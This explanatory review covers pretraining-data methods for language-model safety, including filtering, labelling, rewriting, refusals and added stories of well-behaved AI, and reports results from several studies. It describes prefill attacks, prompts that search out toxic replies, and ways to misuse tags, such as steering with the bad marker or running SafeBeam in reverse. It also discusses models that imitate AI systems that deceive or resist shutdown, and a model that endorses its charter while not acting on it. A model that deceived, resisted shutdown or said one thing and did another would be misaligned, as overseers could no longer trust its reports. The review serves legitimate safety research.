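The Harvard account predicts that a model trained on almost no harmful text would seldom write abuse but would represent toxicity poorly. It would be weak at moderation, and steering it away from its remaining toxicity would do more damage to its other abilities. This should apply to both strict allowlists and strict blocklists. In the invented crawl of a million documents, harmful text made up about 0.15% of what the blocklist kept and 0.02% of what the allowlist kept, both far below the 10% that worked best in the Harvard experiment.

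The prediction applies only if the allowlist also selects against harmful text, because a corpus approved only for its quality may contain plenty of toxic text.

No published study appears to have tested the prediction directly by adding raw toxic text to an allowlisted corpus and giving all the models the same tuning. In the nearest experiment, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), Sam, Goyal and colleagues trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens, including educational pages from FineWeb-Edu, mathematics and code. One model was trained only on text that passed a safety screen. The others were also trained on rewritten or labelled versions of harmful text and examples of refusals, introduced at the start of training or after 20% or 60% of it.

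Under ordinary sampling, the base model trained only on safe text was the most likely to continue harmful prompts in a harmful way. The safest models were those that received the extra material after 20% or 60% of training, and a similar pattern remained after instruction tuning. Probes also separated safe from harmful text more cleanly in models that received the material earlier, especially when it included labels. These results agree with the prediction, but the refusal examples may account for much of the safety gain. Sam and colleagues did not test unaltered toxic text, so the experiment can't show that toxic text itself is useful.

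A model trained on approved text can still learn to refuse obviously harmful requests. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, then fine-tuned it on instructions that included harmful requests paired with refusals. The model almost never complied with direct harmful requests. Fine-tuning apparently gave it enough examples of harm to recognize obvious cases, though it remained more vulnerable to attacks, such as one in which the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer.

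Li and colleagues also invented a set of medical facts about which drugs cause which effects, so that they could control exactly what a model learned. Naming a drug that would produce a harmful effect counted as unsafe, but warning that a drug had a harmful side effect did not. They trained small models on different selections of these facts and then taught every model to refuse unsafe requests.

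With only the unsafe statements removed, the model still gave unsafe answers 30.6% of the time when an attacker wrote the opening of the answer, because it could reverse the harmless warnings. Removing every mention of a harmful effect brought successful attacks close to zero, but accuracy on harmless questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%. The safety gain from removing all exposure to harm is the opposite of what the 4chan experiment would suggest, but it fits the distinction in *Deep Ignorance*, since the attackers wanted facts that the model had never learned.

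## Rewriting, labelling and adding text instead of deleting it

Besides keeping or deleting a harmful page in a crawl, a developer can label it as harmful, have a language model rewrite it, or leave it in place and add better text to the corpus. In the main test of each method, models trained this way were safer than models trained on unfiltered text, and mostly safer than models trained on filtered text. It is less clear whether the gains last through the further training that commercial models receive.

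Labelling and rewriting have the same main weakness as a blocklist: a classifier still has to find the harmful pages, and any it misses enter the training data unchanged. Adding text avoids this problem because the developer doesn't have to find the harmful pages.

*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a page from an image archive that can illustrate how the methods differ. The page is about 84 words long and describes a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. The caption describes the positions of the three victims' bodies and notes that such postcards were popular souvenirs. The rest of the text is a copyright notice, a category link and an invitation to comment. A blocklist for violent text might well remove the page, along with the historical information in it.

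### Labelling good and bad text

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, tested a method called conditional training. It keeps all the text but marks each sentence as good or bad:

1. Split every document into sentences and score each one with a toxicity classifier.
2. Put a "good" marker in front of each sentence that scores below a toxicity threshold, and a "bad" marker in front of the others.
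3. Train the model in the usual way on the text and markers together.
4. When using the model, start its output with the good marker.

*Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) describes the same method and adds that the software sets the probability of both markers to zero during text generation, so neither can appear in the output.

On the postcard page, the sentence about the bodies might get a bad marker and the copyright notice a good one. The model would still learn from the caption what happened in Duluth, but it would learn to write such sentences mainly after a bad marker. (The classifier learned from online comments, so it might also pass the caption, which insults nobody.)

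In terms of probability, a model trained on unmarked text learns a mixture of the two kinds of text:

p(x) = p(good) × p(x | good) + p(bad) × p(x | bad).

Filtering removes the bad text, so the model learns p(x | good) from a smaller corpus. Conditional training keeps the bad text and teaches the model p(x | good) and p(x | bad) separately, with the good marker selecting p(x | good) at generation. If both models learned perfectly from the same labels, they would produce the same distribution of text. Real models learn imperfectly, and the conditional model has an advantage because it also learns grammar and facts from the bad text.

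Korbak and colleagues trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens from The Pile. Conditional training cut the average toxicity of the output from 0.0141 to 0.0011, on a scale from 0 to 1, and filtering gave the second-largest reduction. The conditional model was also slightly better than the ordinary one at predicting the last word of a passage, while the filtered model was worse. When the goal was Python code that followed style rules, the filtered model broke fewer rules than the conditional one and was at least as good at solving programming problems.

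Korbak and colleagues also tried using the markers for only the last half or the last tenth of training, and got more toxic models than when they used markers throughout. They had another language model search for prompts that would provoke toxic replies. After ten rounds, the conditional model was still up to ten times less toxic than the ordinary one, but its toxicity was rising with no sign of levelling off. The classifier that labelled the training data also graded the output, which favors every method that used it.

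These models were tiny even by 2023 standards, so the comparison is now mainly of historical interest. The idea spread quickly, and Google used similar markers in a fraction of the pretraining data for PaLM 2, with good results for toxicity, according to Korbak and colleagues.

### Rewriting, refusals and moral lessons

Maini and colleagues combined labels with three kinds of machine-written text. They first scored the corpus for harm. They had GPT-4o-mini grade a sample of web pages from 0 (safe) to 5, and trained a small classifier on about 10,000 graded examples. They also gave the grading instructions to a larger model, Qwen 2.5 7B. Each page received the higher of the two scores, which catches more harmful pages but also flags more harmless ones.

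The treatment of a page then depended on its score:

- Pages that scored 0 stayed as they were.
- For pages that scored 1 to 3, Llama 3.1 8B wrote new versions that explain the sensitive material, in 12 formats ranging from podcasts to classroom lectures.
- Pages that scored 4 or 5 became conversations in which one person makes a harmful request and another politely declines and explains why. Llama then turned these conversations into articles with a moral lesson.

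The postcard page went through the rewriting step. In the new version, a child asks a parent about the picture, and the parent explains that lynchings were a painful part of the country's history and connected to racism. A model trained on this learns that the event was wrong, which the original page never states. But the part of the conversation that Maini and colleagues print leaves out Duluth, the year and the number of victims. It also has the bodies hanging from trees, which the original does not mention. (The mob used a lamppost.)

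If the page had celebrated the killings, it would probably have scored 4 or 5. Llama would then have written a conversation in which someone asks for text praising a lynching and is turned down.

The researchers also trained a version of the model on harmful text with warning tags inserted at about 5% of word positions. SafeBeam, a cautious way of generating text, uses these tags. It extends several candidate texts at once and checks the model's probability that a warning tag comes next in each. It discards the half with the highest tag probabilities, then continues with the remaining texts to which the model assigns the highest overall probability. If four candidates have tag probabilities of 30%, 10%, 2% and 1%, SafeBeam drops the first two, even if they are the most fluent.

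### What filtering alone achieved

Maini and colleagues measured attack success, the share of harmful requests that a model fulfils, in models with 1.7 billion parameters. They tested each model after pretraining, after instruction tuning that included refusals, and after further training on school mathematics problems. These problems contain nothing harmful, but training on them often weakens a model's refusals.

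| Stage | Ordinary pretraining | Safety pretraining | Safety pretraining with SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 44.1% | 28.8% | 11.6% |
| After instruction tuning | 1.6% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| After mathematics training | 38.8% | 23.0% | 8.3% |

Instruction tuning made all the models look safe, but further training on harmless mathematics data undid most of its effect on the ordinary model. The paper's headline result, a fall in attack success from 38.8% to 8.4%, was measured after the mathematics training. Only about half of that fall comes from the training data, and the rest comes from SafeBeam, which anyone running their own copy of the model can switch off.

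Maini and colleagues also added the measures one at a time and tested each model after the mathematics training. The last two columns show general ability.

| Training data | Attack success | Average of nine tests | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pages | 38.8% | 42.8% | 35.2% |
| Only pages that scored 0 | 43.8% | 42.7% | 34.6% |
| Rewritten pages added | 33.6% | 43.5% | 33.0% |
| Refusals added | 25.1% | not reported | not reported |
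| Moral lessons added | 23.0% | 42.9% | 33.3% |

With filtering alone, the model was 5 points more likely to fulfil harmful requests than with no filtering. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model that has never seen unsafe text does not learn how to respond to it. Part of the difference could be chance, because the paper reports only one rate per model. The filter was also very strict, keeping a page only if both classifiers scored it 0, and a milder one might have done better.

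The largest improvement, 10.2 points, came from adding rewritten pages. Adding moral lessons brought only 2.1 points according to Maini and colleagues' chart, although they credit it with the largest gain. Their text gives a final rate of 20.0% instead of the chart's 23.0%, but the gain from moral lessons would still be the smallest. Adding refusals brought 8.5 points, which is less surprising because refusals closely resemble the test. The rewritten pages contain no refusals, so the gain from adding them is better evidence that a model benefits from reading about harm in a suitable context.

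Most of the web text in every version came from FineWeb-Edu, so it had already passed an allowlist for educational value, and the harm classifiers then worked as a blocklist. The versions differ only in what happened to pages that scored above 0, so the result can't be credited to an allowlist or a blocklist.

Rewriting had little effect on general ability, but scores on trivia questions fell by about 2 points, possibly because a rewritten page can keep the original's message while dropping details such as dates. The phi models, which were trained largely on synthetic text, showed the same weakness on trivia to a greater degree.

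Tags were much less effective when they appeared only in the instruction-tuning data. After the mathematics training, attacks on a model trained this way succeeded about 30% of the time, compared with about 8% for a model trained with tags throughout pretraining.

### When to begin

Sam and colleagues tested whether these measures work best when used from the first token of pretraining. Using the same materials, they introduced the measures at the start, after 20% or 60% of pretraining, or never.

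The best time to start the measures depended on how the model generated text. With ordinary sampling, models that had gone through the mathematics training were safest if the measures had begun after about 20% of pretraining. With SafeBeam, starting at the beginning of pretraining worked best. Sam and colleagues suggest that a model learns what a warning tag means more reliably if it sees tags throughout pretraining, but may learn more from refusals and rewritten pages once it has a basic grasp of language.

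The results were different for attacks that search for text to make a model comply. Under SafeBeam, models that began at 20% or 60% resisted these attacks far better than models that began immediately or never, but timing made no clear difference under ordinary sampling. No starting point was therefore best in every test.

Models that started earlier saw more of the rewritten text and refusals, so timing and amount changed together. Amount alone can't explain the safety results, because the models that saw the most were not always the safest. But it may explain the trivia scores, which were 12.7% for the model that received this material from the start and 6.0% for the one trained only on safe text. The rewritten pages probably restored some facts that the filter had removed, even though Maini and colleagues had found hardly any loss from filtering.

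### Adding accounts of well-behaved AI

*Safety Pretraining* changed harmful pages about any subject, but *Alignment Pretraining* concerns only text about AI, so the postcard page would stay in every version of its corpus. The paper tests a worry known as self-fulfilling misalignment, which is that a model asked to act as an AI assistant might imitate the AI systems that deceive people or resist shutdown in many stories and research papers on the web.

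The researchers trained three models with such text left in, removed or increased. They trained a fourth on ordinary text plus synthetic documents in which an AI system considers a harmful choice and rejects it. These documents made up about 1% of the total, the same proportion as the bad examples in the model with increased text. The blocklist for the filtered model also covered hostile fictional minds such as HAL 9000. It matched 9.3% of the pretraining data, which the researchers replaced with more of the remaining text.

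In the test, each model chose between a good and a bad action in 4,174 situations. For each of 2,671 situations, the researchers had generated thousands of training documents about similar ones. They wrote no documents for the other 1,503, which came from a textbook on AI safety. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action, and includes a fifth model trained on filtered data with good examples added.

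| Text about AI | Before tuning, matched questions | Before tuning, textbook questions | After tuning, matched questions | After tuning, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left in | 44.7% | 39.6% | 34.9% | 29.2% |
| Removed | 30.9% | 21.7% | 30.8% | 24.6% |
| Bad examples added | 50.8% | 40.1% | 26.9% | 19.0% |
| Good examples added | 9.2% | 5.9% | 13.2% | 9.6% |
| Removed, good examples added | 4.2% | 4.0% | 15.6% | 12.8% |

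Adding good examples helped far more than removing bad ones. The additions lowered the rate on matched questions by about 36 points before tuning and 22 points after it, while filtering lowered it by about 14 and 4 points. With the good examples added, filtering brought a small further reduction before tuning and no consistent reduction afterwards.

Tuning made the model with good examples slightly worse. The researchers think this happened because the tuning data dealt with misuse and toxicity, while the test concerned deception and power-seeking.

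Good examples also worked when they were added late in training. A model that received them only in the last 1% of its training chose the bad action 0.9% of the time before tuning and 15.2% afterwards. It had seen about a tenth as many added tokens as the model that received the examples throughout training. A developer could therefore try the method on an existing base model without repeating months of training.

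Adding documents beats filtering partly because the added documents closely match the test. Many of them describe almost the same situation as a question and explain why the good action is right. The textbook questions are a fairer test, but the same language model, Claude Opus 4.5, wrote them in the same format. The models improved much less when the researchers instead added fiction, such as *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion. The finished 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, built in a more conventional way, also chose the bad action only 15.2% of the time on the matched questions.

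The method lowered the average score on seven tests of general ability from 49% to 45% when good examples were present throughout, and to 47% when they came late. It also failed to prevent emergent misalignment, in which further training on one narrow kind of harmful text makes a model misbehave more widely.

A particular drawback of filtering out text about AI is that the filtered model's answers on personality tests were closer to random than the other models', probably because it was trained on so little text about how AI systems behave. This randomness can't fully explain its better score on the main test, where random answers would score 50%.

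### Learning the words without the behavior

A model trained on thousands of accounts of honest AI systems may learn to choose the honest answer in a quiz but still act differently when carrying out a task. Researchers have tested this by adding text during midtraining, the stage between pretraining and later tuning.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* described a test on a model about the size of o4-mini. The researchers trained one copy on 340 million tokens of the good examples from *Alignment Pretraining*, another on the same number of tokens of the bad ones, and a third on neither. They then trained all three to reason about mathematics and code, without any safety training.

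On the original multiple-choice questions, the copies ranked as expected, though the gaps were smaller. On more realistic conversations, good and bad examples led to similar scores, and both did at least as well as no examples. On tasks where the model acted as an agent, the three averages did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that reading about the subject may have made the problem of misbehavior more prominent to the model, however the stories ended.

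Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, distinguished more directly between what a model says and what it does. They invented a world in which an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading voyages, either by following a charter of fair rules or by choosing the cheapest crew. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens about the charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments in which the cheapest crew was also the correct choice under the charter.

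When the charter later called for a crew other than the cheapest, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. The researchers then repeated the fine-tuning with 164 of the examples (2%) changed to favor the cheapest crew over the charter. This second model followed the charter only 13% of the time, but in conversation it recited and endorsed the charter about as often as the first model did.

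The added text also helped to a limited extent with rules that it covered but the fine-tuning examples did not. A model trained on the charter followed two such rules 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that had never been trained on them. Another model, trained with reinforcement learning instead of fine-tuning on examples, sometimes quoted the charter in its reasoning and then chose the cheapest crew anyway.

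These results concern an invented charter. Baines and colleagues ran most versions only once and added the text late in training. A charter that appeared throughout pretraining, or that agreed with the rest of the training data, might be harder to override.

Other developers report better results. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Anthropic reports that documents about Claude's constitution (the principles Claude is meant to follow) and stories about admirable AI systems were surprisingly effective against harmful behavior by AI agents. Baines and colleagues report that the benefits of the constitution documents could persist through reinforcement learning. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), Li, Wichers and colleagues trained two models on different descriptions of how they should behave, then gave both the same alignment tuning. The models could end up with different values.

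The disagreement may come mostly from differences in later tuning. Added text seems to influence what a model learns from ambiguous tuning data. It has much less influence when the tuning clearly rewards something else, as 164 examples did in the dispatch experiment. Developers can't rely on added text to make up for badly chosen tuning data.

### Cost, bias and misuse

Rewriting a corpus takes a lot of compute. Reading or writing a token takes about 2 operations per model parameter, a third of what training on one takes. Writing 100 billion tokens with Llama 3.1 8B, as Maini and colleagues did, therefore takes about 1.6 × 10²¹ operations, a quarter of what it takes to train a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 600 billion tokens. Scoring all 600 billion tokens with Qwen 2.5 7B would take more than that entire training run.

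This extra compute matters less for large models, because the scoring model can stay the same size. For a model with 70 billion parameters, scoring every training token with Qwen would add only about 3% to the training compute. Labelling with a small classifier takes even less compute, and adding a few hundred million tokens late in training probably takes the least.

A rewritten corpus also picks up the biases of the model that wrote it. When Maini and colleagues tried Llama models as harm classifiers, the models often gave scores of 4 or 5 to pages that human graders scored 0. Llama 3.1 8B misjudged, for example, a jokey article about robotic sunglasses that opens with the end of the world. The researchers chose Qwen for the scoring but still used Llama for the rewriting, so its excessive caution may have affected 100 billion tokens of text. Rewriting could also serve the censors Ball and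 Hackemann worry about, who could replace accounts of a massacre with a plausible alternative instead of deleting them and leaving a gap that someone may notice.

Labels carry a different risk, because people can also use them to make a model produce bad text. Someone with a copy of a conditionally trained model could start its output with the bad marker. With a tagged model, they could run SafeBeam in reverse and keep the candidates most likely to lead to a warning tag. A company can prevent this while the model stays on its own servers, but not after releasing the weights.

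### When deletion is the better choice

Deletion is better when the facts themselves are dangerous. Maini and colleagues designed their rewriting to preserve information, which is useful for harmless facts but would also preserve a method for making a virus more contagious. Adding a paragraph about ethics would leave the method just as usable, and a label would only help someone find it. For an open-weight model, removing weapons-related knowledge from the data before training is therefore safer than adding context to it, though the protein experiments showed that removal has limits.

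Korbak and colleagues marked sentences that contained private details such as phone numbers and addresses, and the model trained on the marked text revealed fewer of them. But it still trained on those details, so some may be recoverable. Developers also have no reason to use compute to rewrite spam or duplicates, and they can't keep illegal material even if they label it.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Anthropic, 2026) describes confining a model's dual-use knowledge to modules that can be switched on or off. This may allow a model to keep dangerous knowledge without giving everyone access to it. For example, a company could presumably turn the virology module on for a vaccine laboratory and leave it off for everyone else.

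*Alignment Pretraining* also suggests removing text that could help a model evade oversight. For example, detailed descriptions of how developers monitor a model's reasoning might help it work out when someone is watching. The paper suggests putting other discussion of misaligned AI in context and adding good examples.
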